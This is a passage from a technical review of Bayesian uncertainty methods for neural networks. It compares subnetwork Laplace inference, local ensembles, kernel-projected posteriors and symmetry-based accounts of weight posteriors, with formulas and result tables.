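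The second experiment compared subsets of large networks with full inference over small ones. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units. On the wine-quality data, with 11 inputs, that gives 600, 1,200, 3,100 and 11,200 weights. For each network, Daxberger and colleagues kept only a subset of its weights random, matching the subset's size to each smaller network in turn and choosing the weights by the largest-variance rule. They used three tabular datasets, each with its standard split and a "gap" split that tests predictions away from the training data.

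The largest networks usually had the best log-likelihood under full inference, except on two of the gap splits. They remained the best when the number of random weights was limited to the total number of weights in a small network. In three of the six cases, the log-likelihood rose sharply as the subset grew, then levelled off. Daxberger and colleagues concluded that, for the same amount of computation, it is better to model part of a large network than all of a small one.

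That is a reasonable practical conclusion, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. A larger network also makes different mean predictions, and better means raise the log-likelihood regardless of the uncertainty. The plateaus are clearer evidence for the view because the mean predictions stay the same along each curve. They suggest that the later weights added little that was measurable on the test data for those datasets.

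Daxberger and colleagues conjectured that the abundance of flat directions explains these results, but they did not test this. They wrote "degenerate directions (i.e. weights)", treating directions and weights as the same thing. A plateau could also occur because the remaining weights are strongly correlated with ones already in the subset, or because the prior chosen by validation makes the remaining weights hardly matter.

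### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet-18, which has 11,168,000 weights. Daxberger and colleagues chose a subset of 42,438 weights (0.38%), the largest for which they could handle a full covariance matrix. That matrix takes 7.2 gigabytes, while one for the whole network would take about 500 terabytes. They trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, then tested on digits rotated by up to 180° and on images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels.

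The table gives the average log-likelihood, the mean log-probability of the correct class, where numbers closer to zero are better. The single network uses the trained weights with no posterior, and the ensemble averages five separately trained networks. SWAG here is a complete posterior with some correlations, and VOGN is a mean-field method.

| Test images | Largest-variance subset | Random subset | Single network | Ensemble | SWAG | VOGN |
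|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unrotated | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| MNIST, 30° | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| MNIST, 60° | −2.10 | −3.85 | −4.29 | −3.60 | −2.95 | −1.92 |
| MNIST, 90° | −3.35 | −6.46 | −7.18 | −6.39 | −5.63 | −2.91 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | −0.27 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.48 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption level 1 | −0.51 | −0.91 | −0.96 | −0.50 | −0.89 | −0.99 |
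| CIFAR-10, corruption level 5 | −1.47 | −2.82 | −3.03 | −1.88 | −2.31 | −2.00 |

The subset method beat every other method on the most corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and it was far ahead of the ensemble on images rotated by 45° or more. Storing its covariance takes as much memory as about 163 networks, so Daxberger and colleagues also tried larger ensembles. These stopped improving at around 15 members and still scored worse than the subset method under strong distortion. Even with a much smaller subset of 1,000 weights, whose covariance takes 4 megabytes, the method was competitive with the five-member ensemble.

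The subset did worse than other methods in several tests. On digits rotated by 30° or less, it scored worse than the single network it started from, because it added uncertainty to predictions that were mostly right. VOGN scored better than the subset from 60° onwards. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had a better log-likelihood on clean images and practically tied with the subset at corruption level 1. The ensemble also had a lower error rate (6% against 9% on clean images) and a better Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, at every level.

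On rotated digits, every method in the table did worse at 90° than a uniform guess, which would give each of the ten digits a probability of 10% and score −2.30. The subset was much less overconfident than most of the others, but it was still overconfident.

Making a network less confident on every input, familiar or not, would improve its scores on distorted images, so a better test is whether its uncertainty separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers, the ensemble separated the two sets best, scoring 0.91 where 1 is perfect. All the other methods scored close to the single network's 0.86. With digits and pictures of clothing, the subset did clearly better than the single network, but SWAG did better still. The evidence that using a subset helps detect unfamiliar inputs is therefore mixed.

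### Why a large variance is a poor guide

The selection rule fits badly with the argument for the method. In that argument, flat directions are uninformative, which suggests keeping the weights that the data determined most. But the rule keeps the weights with the largest posterior variances, which are the ones the data determined least.

Daxberger and colleagues encountered this problem with ResNet-18. When they estimated the variances with diagonal Laplace, the rule selected weights in dead ReLU units. The Jacobian entries for these weights were zero on all the training data, so the weights kept their full prior variance, the largest possible. But they had little effect on the network's function, and a covariance matrix over them would have been almost useless.

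The image experiments used SWAG variances instead. A dead weight, which receives no training gradient, hardly moves during training, so SWAG gives it almost no variance and the rule doesn't select it. This solved the practical problem but changed what the rule measures, because a dead weight has the largest variance under the Laplace posterior and one of the smallest under SWAG. The successful image results therefore support selection by SWAG variance. The Wasserstein argument justifies that selection only if SWAG's variances resemble those of the posterior, which they don't for dead weights.

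The underlying difficulty is that the Wasserstein distance compares weights, whereas the goal is to preserve predictions. If the weights are independent and the network has one output, the predictive variance is

$$V(x)=\sum_d J_d(x)^2\,\sigma_d^2$$

so each weight's contribution is its variance times its squared Jacobian entry. A weight with a variance of 1 and a Jacobian entry of zero contributes nothing. One with a variance of 0.01 and a Jacobian entry of 10 contributes 1.

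On the training inputs, the two factors also partly offset each other, because a weight with larger squared Jacobian entries has a smaller posterior variance. Let g be the average squared Jacobian entry of a weight over N training inputs, and let σ² be the noise variance. Diagonal Laplace gives that weight a variance of 1/(Ng/σ² + α), so its average contribution on those inputs is g/(Ng/σ² + α). The table shows this contribution for N/σ² = 100 and α = 1.

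| Average squared Jacobian entry, g | Variance of the weight | Average contribution to predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

As g rises, the variance falls and the contribution grows. On inputs like the training data, ranking these weights by variance therefore puts them in reverse order of contribution. This error matters most among the flattest weights, because the contribution levels off once the data have determined a weight well.

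The order can reverse on inputs that activate a dead neuron, as x = 5 did for the neuron max(x − 3, 0). The neuron's outgoing weight then has a large variance and a large Jacobian entry, so keeping dead weights could be sensible if unusual inputs activate the neuron. Daxberger and colleagues did not include the diagonal Laplace version in their result tables for rotated and corrupted images, so their experiments don't show whether this happens in ResNet-18.

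### Tests and replacements of the rule

*Laplace Redux* (2021), which accompanied a software library for Laplace approximations, presented the largest-variance rule again. The most direct test is *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026), which proved that any subset underestimates the average predictive variance of the full linearised Laplace posterior, and that adding weights to a subset never increases the shortfall. This is because freezing a weight is like learning its exact value, and learning something about a Gaussian can only reduce its variance.

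Their proof keeps the prior precision fixed. With Daxberger and colleagues' rescaling, a subset can also overestimate the output variance. In the two-weight model before any data arrive, the output at (1, 0) has a variance of 1, but freezing w₂ and halving the prior precision raises it to 2.

Raha and colleagues proved a second theorem, which compares the largest-variance rule with their own rule of keeping the weights with the largest average squared Jacobian entries. As the training set grows, the probability that their rule selects the best subset of its size approaches 1, and so does the probability that the largest-variance rule, with diagonal Laplace variances, selects the worst. The theorem requires equal prior variances and a symmetry condition under which correlations do not favor one weight over another.

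The theorem also requires k³ log p to be small compared with N, where k is the size of the subset, p is the number of weights, and N is the number of training examples. In the experiment on song data, which used 463,715 training songs, k³ log p is about three times N even for the smallest subset, 50 of the 98,801 weights. The theorem explains how the rule can fail, but it does not cover the networks tested, so the evidence for those has to come from the experiments.

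The Jacobian-based rule also did better in the experiments. On the song data, where the network predicts a song's release year, Raha and colleagues measured the gap between the subset's predictive standard deviation and the full posterior's. The gap shrank quickly as they added weights with large Jacobian entries, and much more slowly with the largest-variance rule. For ResNets with about 270,000 to 860,000 weights on CIFAR-10, the gap was roughly ten times smaller with the Jacobian-based rule.

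They also tested decision-making with the wheel bandit, in which a program repeatedly picks one of five options and has to discover a rare situation where one of them gives 50 times the usual reward. A program with poor uncertainty estimates stops exploring too early. The table shows the average total reward lost over 16,000 rounds, with standard errors, for a network of 11,001 weights.

| Weights modelled | 100 weights | 500 weights |
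|---|---|---|
| Largest variances | 47,185 ± 7,275 | 33,796 ± 7,465 |
| Last weights in the network | 35,340 ± 7,577 | 30,556 ± 7,943 |
| Largest squared Jacobian entries | 38,177 ± 6,905 | 8,212 ± 355 |
| Largest squared Jacobian entries, refined for correlations | 21,569 ± 5,895 | 8,617 ± 575 |

Without a posterior, the program lost 43,299, so choosing 100 weights for their large variances was no better than having no uncertainty estimate. The Jacobian-based rules did much better with 500 weights, but with 100 only the refined version did.

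These results are strong evidence against the rule as Daxberger and colleagues derived it. They are weaker evidence against the method behind the ResNet-18 results, because Raha and colleagues left out the prior rescaling and used diagonal Laplace variances, which Daxberger and colleagues had already stopped using for image networks. The theorems and the comparisons on songs and images also average over inputs from the same source as the training data, and dead weights are least useful for such inputs.

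Subnetwork inference also did poorly in a later benchmark, *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* (Linhard and Filippone, 2026), which ranked five methods on eight small tabular datasets. It had the worst average rank on all six measures and came last in log-likelihood on all four classification datasets. The only statistically significant difference was that a network whose stochastic weights were chosen at random beat subnetwork inference on classification log-likelihood. However, Linhard and Filippone tuned the priors of the rival networks to match a Gaussian process, a standard model for smooth functions, so the choice of weights was not the only difference between the methods.

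Random subsets also have support in much larger models. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) used uniformly random subsets for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It proved that, under mild regularity conditions, the resulting estimate converges rapidly to the covariance from the full Laplace approximation. This is consistent with the poor results of random subsets on ResNet-18, because the proof does not guarantee that 0.38% of the weights is enough. The fraction would be smaller still for models with billions of weights, since a covariance over 40,000 weights, or 0.004% of a billion, already takes 6.4 gigabytes of memory.

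In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, Faller and Martin (2025) selected directions instead of single weights. They derived the set of directions whose predictive covariance is closest to that of the full posterior on a chosen set of inputs. In their experiments, a set of directions numbering less than 1% of the weights could closely match the full posterior. The exact solution usually takes too much computation, but an approximation that takes less did better than Daxberger and colleagues' subsets in many cases. The drawback is storage, since a thousand directions for ResNet-18 would take about 45 gigabytes, while the covariance of a thousand weights would take 4 megabytes.

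In the two-weight example, keeping only the flat direction (1, −1) gives predictive variances of 0 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1), very close to the correct values of 0.00995 and 2. Keeping only one of the weights is far less accurate. But if all the inputs of interest resemble (1, 1), the best single direction to keep is the steep one, (1, 1), and the flat one is useless.

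## The view that flat directions hold the uncertainty that matters

On this view, we should doubt a prediction if other weight settings fit the training data equally well but give a different answer. Near a trained network, these settings lie along the flat directions, so a posterior should be wide along them and narrow along the rest. Maddox and colleagues wanted to ignore flat directions because the data carry no information about them, while this view keeps them for the same reason.

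### Scoring a prediction by its flat part

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, turned this idea into a test for single inputs. For a network with one output, J(x) is the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to the weights. The test removes the part of this gradient that lies along the m steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian and measures the length of what remains:

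$$\mathcal{E}_m(x)=\big\lVert (I-UU^{\top})\,J(x)^{\top}\big\rVert$$

The columns of U are the m steepest eigenvectors. Randomly perturbing the weights within the remaining, flat subspace gives linearised predictions whose standard deviation is proportional to this score. The perturbed networks are the "local ensemble", and they all have nearly the same training loss.

If m is too small, the flat subspace includes directions that the data have determined, and the score is too high. If m is too large, the score misses some of the flat directions. In a toy regression, detection was best at m = 10.

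The prior precision α keeps the variance of the Laplace approximation finite even when eigenvalues are close to zero. Madras and colleagues argued that the approximation breaks down in this situation because it divides by those eigenvalues, but that is true only of the formula without a prior. The Laplace approximation and the local ensemble therefore differ less than their argument implies. Both give flat directions the most weight, though the local ensemble leaves out the steep ones altogether.

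To check the score, they trained 20 networks from different random starts on each of four tabular datasets and compared the score with how much the networks disagreed at each test input. The correlation was 0.87 on wine quality, 0.76 on two other datasets and 0.50 on diabetes data.

Another experiment deliberately created flat directions by adding input features that were linear combinations of existing ones, so the training data did not determine how to divide the effect between the old and new features. Some test inputs broke this linear relation, and the score detected them better than three measures of distance to the nearest familiar example did.

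The results on photographs of celebrities were mixed. The training set contained only faces for which a label, such as being male, agreed with an unrelated attribute, such as wearing glasses. The networks misclassified at least 90% of the test faces for which the two disagreed. The standard measure of detection is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. For the label "male", a version of the score based on the gradient of the loss reached 0.77 when the attribute was glasses and 0.68 when it was hats. For the label "attractive", it scored about 0.45 with either attribute, slightly below chance.

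One possible reason is that a network that relies on the face and one that relies on the glasses are separate solutions, far apart in weight space. A local ensemble explores only the weights near one solution, and Madras and colleagues acknowledged that it cannot fully replace an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### A posterior confined to the kernel

Miani and colleagues built a complete posterior from the same idea. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of the stacked training Jacobian J. Then I − P projects onto the kernel, and the projected posterior is

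$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\ \alpha^{-1}(I-P)\big)$$

It has a variance of 1/α in every direction within the kernel and no variance in any direction perpendicular to it. It takes the kernel from the GGN instead of the Hessian, because the Hessian's residual terms can add curvature in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. For a linearised network with one output, the predictive variance is

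$$V(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\big\lVert (I-P)\,J(x)^{\top}\big\rVert^2$$

which is the square of a local-ensemble score, divided by α, with every determined direction removed.

At a training input, J(x) is one of the rows of J, so the projection removes all of it and the predictive variance is zero. At a new input, the variance is positive if J(x) is not a linear combination of the rows of J, in which case adding it to J would raise the rank.

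The second result is weaker than it sounds because, in a network with a large kernel, almost any new image will raise the rank, including an ordinary test image of a familiar kind. The variance for such an image is positive but may be tiny. Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the size of the variance, which the result doesn't specify.

The projected posterior is exact under strong assumptions: the network is linear in its weights, it fits the training outputs perfectly, and those outputs have no noise. Along a right singular vector of J with singular value s, the linearised Laplace variance is 1/(s²/σ² + α), where σ² is the noise variance. As σ² shrinks to zero, this variance goes to zero for every positive s but stays at 1/α when s = 0, which gives the projected posterior.

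Miani and colleagues also showed that, when σ² = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two covariances is at most 1/(τ + α), where τ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the GGN. This bound is useful if τ is much larger than α, but if τ is much smaller, the bound is about 1/α, as large as the largest variance in either posterior.

The prior precision also has a closed form. If k is the number of directions outside the kernel, the derivation gives α = k/‖ŵ‖², although the ratio is inverted in the paper's lemma. This is MacKay's condition for α with his γ replaced by k, because each direction now counts as either fully determined or completely undetermined.

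### Why approximate posteriors underfit

Approximate posteriors often predict less accurately than the trained network they start from. Miani and colleagues call this underfitting and define it as a difference between the average prediction under the posterior and the trained network's prediction on the training data.

They proved that linearised Laplace leaves some variance at the training inputs if the rows of J are linearly independent. With a noise variance of 1, the variance at each training input, summed over the O outputs, satisfies

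$$\frac{O\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\alpha}\;\le\;V(x)\;\le\;\frac{O\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\alpha}$$

where γ and λ are here the smallest and largest singular values of J. They concluded that linearised Laplace underfits.

But the theorem is about the spread of the predictions, not their average, which is what their definition of underfitting uses. In regression, the average prediction of the linearised network is exactly the trained network's output, so linearised Laplace does not underfit by that definition. In classification the spread does matter, because averaging over it makes the class probabilities more even.

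The spread also depends on the assumed noise. For a general noise variance σ², each term s²/(s² + α) becomes σ²s²/(s² + ασ²), which never exceeds σ². If the data are nearly noise-free and the likelihood reflects this, linearised Laplace also has almost no variance at the training inputs. Some variance there is correct when the data are noisy, so the projected posterior is overconfident. In the two-weight example with a noise variance of 1, the correct variance at the training input is 0.67, but the projected posterior gives zero. Miani and colleagues limited their claims to low-noise data, such as clearly labelled images, and left noisy data as an open problem.

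Mean-field approximations have a more serious problem, as in the two-weight example: their samples leave the kernel and change the training predictions.

Even the full Laplace covariance can fail when the sampled weights are used in the original network instead of the linearised one. In 2024 Hrittik Roy and colleagues traced this to the fact that the set of equivalent weights is curved, so a long straight step leaves it.

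In the one-neuron network a·max(bx, 0), for example, a single step of (1, −1) from a = b = 1 reduced the output to zero. Ten smaller steps, each raising a by 10% and lowering b by 10%, stay close to the curve of equivalent settings and reduce the output by only about 10%. Roy and colleagues proposed sampling similarly, with a random walk that recomputes the curvature as it goes. This keeps the original network but requires much more computation than a single draw from a Gaussian.

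### Projecting one batch at a time

To sample from the projected posterior, one draws a random vector with variance 1/α in every direction, removes the part outside the kernel, and adds the result to ŵ. Computing the projection directly requires inverting JJᵀ, which has N × O rows and columns. For CIFAR-10, this matrix has 500,000 rows and would take a terabyte of memory.

Miani and colleagues avoided this by splitting the training set into batches. A weight change leaves all the training predictions unchanged only if it does so for every batch, so the kernel of J is the intersection of the batches' kernels. John von Neumann had shown that one can project onto an intersection by projecting onto each space in turn, over and over. For a batch with Jacobian J_b, the step is

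$$v\;\leftarrow\;v-J_b^{\top}(J_bJ_b^{\top})^{-1}J_b\,v$$

With 16 images and ten outputs, the matrix to invert has only 160 rows. The program computes the inverses once and stores them. Automatic differentiation computes products with the Jacobian J_b without storing it. One pass through all the batches takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, and each sample needs several passes.

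The number of passes it needs depends on the angles between the batches' Jacobians. For two batches of one image each, with one output and gradients of length 1, each pass multiplies the error by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. This factor is 0.25 at 60° and 0.992 at 5°, where reducing the error tenfold takes about 300 passes.

The slow direction in that example has a GGN eigenvalue of 0.004, compared with 2.0 for the steep one. An algorithm that stops early therefore keeps part of the variance in nearly flat directions. That may be desirable, but the guarantee of zero variance on the training data then holds only approximately.

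With batches of S images, the stored inverses take N × S × O² numbers, which would be about 80 terabytes for ImageNet and its thousand classes. Miani and colleagues therefore proposed a looser version, the loss-projected posterior, which preserves the loss on each training image instead of all its outputs. Each image then contributes one row, the gradient of its loss, instead of a thousand. On ImageNet, this gives a model with 28 million weights a kernel of at least 26.7 million dimensions. In the original version, the row count doesn't guarantee a nonzero kernel.

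The looser version offers less protection because, to first order, it fixes only one combination of an image's outputs and lets the others change. It also conflicts with the assumption of a perfect fit. The gradient of a squared-error loss is the residual times the Jacobian, so if the network fits an image exactly, the gradient is zero and that image places no constraint on the weights.

### Results on image classifiers

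Miani and colleagues first tested small convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing, and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. They used 1,000 iterations of the projection algorithm and 30 samples for each prediction.

On ordinary test images, the projected posterior behaved almost exactly like the trained network. On CIFAR-10, both had an accuracy of 89.4%, an average log-likelihood of −0.42 and an average confidence of 95.2%. The projected posterior therefore avoided underfitting but did not reduce the network's overconfidence.

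The loss-projected posterior did change the predictions, but it made them worse. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 85.5% and its log-likelihood was −2.64, below the −2.30 of a uniform guess. The paper also reports calibration errors for these tests, but they cannot be right. It gives errors of around 0.79 for the digits network, whose accuracy and average confidence are both about 98%, so the calibration error can be at most 0.04.

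The table shows how well each method separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The single network uses its highest class probability, and the others use the variance of their class scores.

| Training images, then unfamiliar images | Single network | Projected | Loss-projected | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, then clothing | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
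| Clothing, then digits | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, then house numbers | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| House numbers, then CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The projected posterior clearly beat the single network only when trained on clothing. Its advantage over the Laplace baselines is larger but harder to interpret, because the projected posteriors used linearised predictions while the last-layer and diagonal baselines ran the original network. Part of the difference may come from linearisation rather than the kernel.

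A fairer comparison used a network with 3.9 million weights, trained on celebrity faces, leaving out those that were bald or had glasses or a moustache. The task was to detect the excluded faces, or photographs of food. The methods in the table, other than the single network and the ensemble, had memory for at most about 300 vectors the length of the weight vector.

| Method | Food | Bald | Glasses | Moustache |
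|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest class score | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Projected posterior | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Linearised Laplace, low rank | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Local ensemble | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

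This is the best evidence for the view. The local ensemble discards the steepest directions and does almost as well as linearised Laplace, which keeps them, so the information that separates familiar faces from unfamiliar ones must lie mostly in the other directions. But the result doesn't show that confining the posterior to the exact kernel helps much. The projected posterior's lead over linearised Laplace on the faces is only 0.01 or 0.02, about the size of the variation between runs.

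The largest test used a vision transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The test had to use the loss-projected version of the algorithm, with 15 iterations and five samples. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and the log-likelihood from −1.36 to −1.43, while the average calibration error improved from 0.136 to 0.107. The score for detecting photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes, rose from 0.751 to 0.756. The algorithm can therefore run on a model of this size, but an increase of 0.005 with no repeated runs is not evidence of better detection.

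### A cheaper score

If the aim is only to flag unfamiliar inputs, there is no need to sample weights. For a network with several outputs, the predictive variance under the projected posterior, summed over the outputs, is proportional to

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\lVert J(x)\,U\rVert^2$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the determined directions. The Lanczos algorithm can estimate the steepest of these by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the GGN. The difficulty is storage, because each direction is as long as the weight vector.

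In 2024 Miani, Beretta and Hauberg proposed compressing each direction as soon as Lanczos produces it. They multiply it by a random matrix that approximately preserves lengths and angles, and store only the shorter vector that results, called a sketch. For a given accuracy, the length of the sketch grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. In the test on faces, they kept 1,000 directions as sketches of a million numbers each, which takes 4 gigabytes instead of the 15 needed without sketching.

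With memory for only three full vectors, the results varied widely. On the held-out faces, sketching scored 0.72 on average and local ensembles 0.67. But when a small network trained on digits was tested on detecting clothing, sketching scored 0.26, far worse than chance, while diagonal Laplace and an ensemble both scored 0.94. This is probably because, when U contains few directions, the uncertainty score is close to the total size of the Jacobian, which can be smaller for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

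### When flat directions change predictions

These results are compatible with those of Maddox and colleagues, who moved a network along its flat directions and found that over 99% of test images kept their labels. The findings seem contradictory, but they concern different inputs, measurements and step lengths.

Probably little of the test images' Jacobians lies in the kernel, because those images resembled the training images. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where the projected posterior left accuracy and log-likelihood on test images unchanged. Flat directions matter more when a larger part of an input's Jacobian lies in the kernel, as seems to happen for a bald face when the training set had no bald faces. Labels are also less sensitive than the variance of the class scores, the measure the detection tests used.

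The steps also differ in length. Maddox and colleagues took steps at most half as long as the weight vector. With α = k/‖ŵ‖², a step drawn from the projected posterior is typically √((D − k)/k) times as long as the weight vector. For the 28-million-weight transformer, whose loss gradients span at most 1.3 million dimensions, this ratio is at least 4.5, which makes the step at least nine times as long as the longest that Maddox and colleagues tried. Nobody has shown that such long steps preserve the original network's predictions on training or test images.

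Directions in the kernel also differ in how much they affect predictions. The projected posterior gives full variance even to pure symmetries such as ReLU rescaling, which add nothing to the linearised predictive variance at any input. The variance that the kernel adds at the inputs of interest depends on how much of J(x) lies in the kernel there.

Restricting uncertainty to the exact kernel may also be too strict, because the projected posterior gives no variance to directions whose eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. This matters most when the Jacobian has more rows than columns. The small digits networks have tens of thousands of weights and Jacobians with 600,000 rows, so their kernels may contain little beyond the symmetries. Any useful uncertainty would then come from nearly flat directions, which linearised Laplace keeps and an exact projection removes.

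The size of the uncertainty in a flat direction comes entirely from the prior. Halving α doubles the projected posterior's variance at every input but leaves the ranking of inputs by variance unchanged. The detection scores depend only on that ranking, so they can support the view that flat directions show where a network is uncertain, but they can't support any particular figure for how uncertain it is.

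## The view that symmetry and the prior explain the flat directions

The prior alone sets the size of the uncertainty along a flat direction. Some researchers think most of the uncertainty in a large network's weights is of this kind. Many settings of an overparameterised network's weights produce the same function, and the posterior spreads over all of them in proportions that depend on the prior. A large variance in a weight then mostly reflects the freedom to change the weights without changing the function, and the predictions may still be quite certain.

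Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) developed this view in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, using both theory and very long sampling runs. One of them, David Rügamer, then asked what happens to the weights when the data are unlimited.

### A straight line written with many weights

Their first example is a network with one input, one output and M hidden neurons that have no nonlinearity. If b_m is the incoming weight of neuron m and a_m its outgoing weight, the network computes

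$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_m b_m\,x$$

A linear network with one input, one output and one hidden layer of M neurons has 2M weights, but its function depends only on the slope, β = Σ a_m b_m. Suppose the data fix the slope exactly and the prior gives every weight the same variance, 1/α. Flipping the signs of both weights of a neuron changes nothing, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero, and weights of different neurons are uncorrelated. The M products a_m b_m have the same posterior mean and add up to β, so the covariance between a neuron's two weights is β/M.

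The table shows the result for a slope of 1 and a prior variance of 1. The last column gives the standard deviation the slope would have if the weights had the same variances but were independent; the correct standard deviation is zero.

| Neurons, M | Variance of each weight | Covariance of a neuron's two weights | Standard deviation of the slope with independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 1.4 |
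| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 32 |

As M grows, each weight's variance approaches the prior variance and the covariances vanish, so someone who examined the weights one or two at a time could not tell that the network had been trained on any data. Kobialka and colleagues put the difference between each weight's variance and the prior variance at order 1/M², but an exact calculation gives about 1/M.

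The M covariances still matter. They add up to β, so the average prediction comes entirely from them. A Gaussian that includes them gives the right average slope, but with 100 neurons the slope's standard deviation is still 9.9. The data constrain a sum of products, and a single Gaussian spread over all the equivalent settings cannot represent that constraint.

### Sharing one neuron among several copies

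ReLU networks have a similar freedom, which Kobialka and colleagues describe as splitting a neuron. For example, a two-neuron network can compute the same function as the one-neuron network a·max(bx, 0) with a = b = 1. If both weights of the first neuron are √ρ and both weights of the second are √(1 − ρ), the neurons contribute ρ·max(x, 0) and (1 − ρ)·max(x, 0), which add up to max(x, 0) for any ρ between 0 and 1.

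The squared length of the weights is 2ρ + 2(1 − ρ) = 2 for any share ρ. Splitting therefore changes neither the likelihood nor the density under a Gaussian prior, so all splits are equally probable. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also preserves the function, but it changes the length of the weight vector, so some scales have higher prior density than others.

Some shares are more likely than others even though the density is equal at every split, because some splits have more nearby weight settings. Around a copy whose weight vector has length r, the volume in the p directions perpendicular to it grows like rᵖ, where p is the number of inputs. The product of these volumes is largest when the copies are equal. Kobialka and colleagues derived that the shares of k copies follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1, with a concentration of (p +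 1)/2 for each copy. With two copies, a share averages one half, and its standard deviation falls from 0.19 with five inputs to 0.016 with a thousand, where nearly all the posterior lies close to an even split.

If the number of copies grows in proportion to the width M, the mean of each copy's weights shrinks like 1/√M, and the covariance between weights in different copies shrinks like 1/M².

These results describe the posterior very close to the shortest weight settings that compute the function. Kobialka and colleagues assume that a substantial part of the posterior lies there, but their linear example shows that this is not always true. With 100 neurons, a prior variance of 1 and a slope of 1, the shortest settings have a squared length of 2, while the average squared length under the posterior is 198. High-dimensional distributions have most of their probability far from their densest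 point, and a wide network with little data may behave like this example.

### Why single weights look like the prior

Kobialka and colleagues call the resemblance between the posterior of the weights and their prior "prior conformity". They explain it with the Laplace approximation, in which directions in the kernel keep their full prior variance because the data add no curvature there. This also limits how much the variance of single weights can fall on average, because each fully determined direction reduces the total variance by only one prior variance. A 28-million-weight model trained on CIFAR-10 can have at most 500,000 determined directions, so under this approximation its weights keep at least 98% of their prior variance on average.

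A second result concerns whole layers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of any one layer by 1.01 multiplies the output by 1.01, and it makes no difference which layer it is. From this, Kobialka and colleagues proved that the quantity

$$\alpha_l\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2-d_l$$

is the same for every layer l, where W_l contains the layer's d_l weights and α_l is their prior precision. The first term would equal d_l under the prior, so the quantity measures how far the data have moved the layer's squared length from its prior value. In the linear network with 100 neurons it is about −1 for both layers.

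The total is the same in every layer, so a layer with fewer weights has to deviate more per weight. Kobialka and colleagues' network for the airfoil dataset has five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons. Not counting biases, its first layer has 80 weights and each middle layer has 256, so the total per weight is about three times as large in the first layer. The theorem does not strictly apply to this network, which has biases, but it suggests that middle layers should look most like the prior.

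### What the sampling runs found

Kobialka and colleagues used Markov chains to sample the posterior without assuming its shape. These chains are random walks through weight space whose samples follow the exact posterior in the long run. They started each chain from a separately trained network and kept 1,000 samples per chain. The largest run, on the airfoil data, used 10,000 chains and produced 10 million samples. Other runs produced 8 million samples for radar data, 1 million for bicycle rentals, and 1 million for a small convolutional network trained on clothing images.

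In the middle layers, the distributions of single weights and pairs of weights closely matched the Gaussian prior. In the first and last layers they were narrow or had several peaks, which Kobialka and colleagues attributed partly to the biases. A much smaller network with one hidden layer, on the airfoil data, instead showed sharp patterns reflecting its symmetries. In networks with one hidden layer, redundant groups of neurons became more common as the networks got wider, until nearly every sample contained some.

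They also found that pairs of weights in the larger of the two networks they compared were still correlated in an intricate pattern. They concluded that weights look like the prior mainly because plotting one weight at a time averages over all the others. The same is true of the linear network. Their evidence is a picture of the correlation matrix, and they did not measure how much the correlations contribute to the predictions.

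The predictions improved quickly with the first chains and levelled off after about 10 to 20, with only slow gains from then on. This would be expected if most of the posterior consists of different weight settings that compute the same few functions. The 16 neurons of a single hidden layer have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orderings, so 20 chains cannot have explored all the weight settings. But all the chains started from networks trained in the same way, so the plateau shows only that more chains of that kind add little.

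Sampling also predicted the airfoil data better than an ensemble that took about as long to produce. Ten chains reached an average log predictive density of 0.77, while the ensemble of 125 trained networks reached 0.03.

### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

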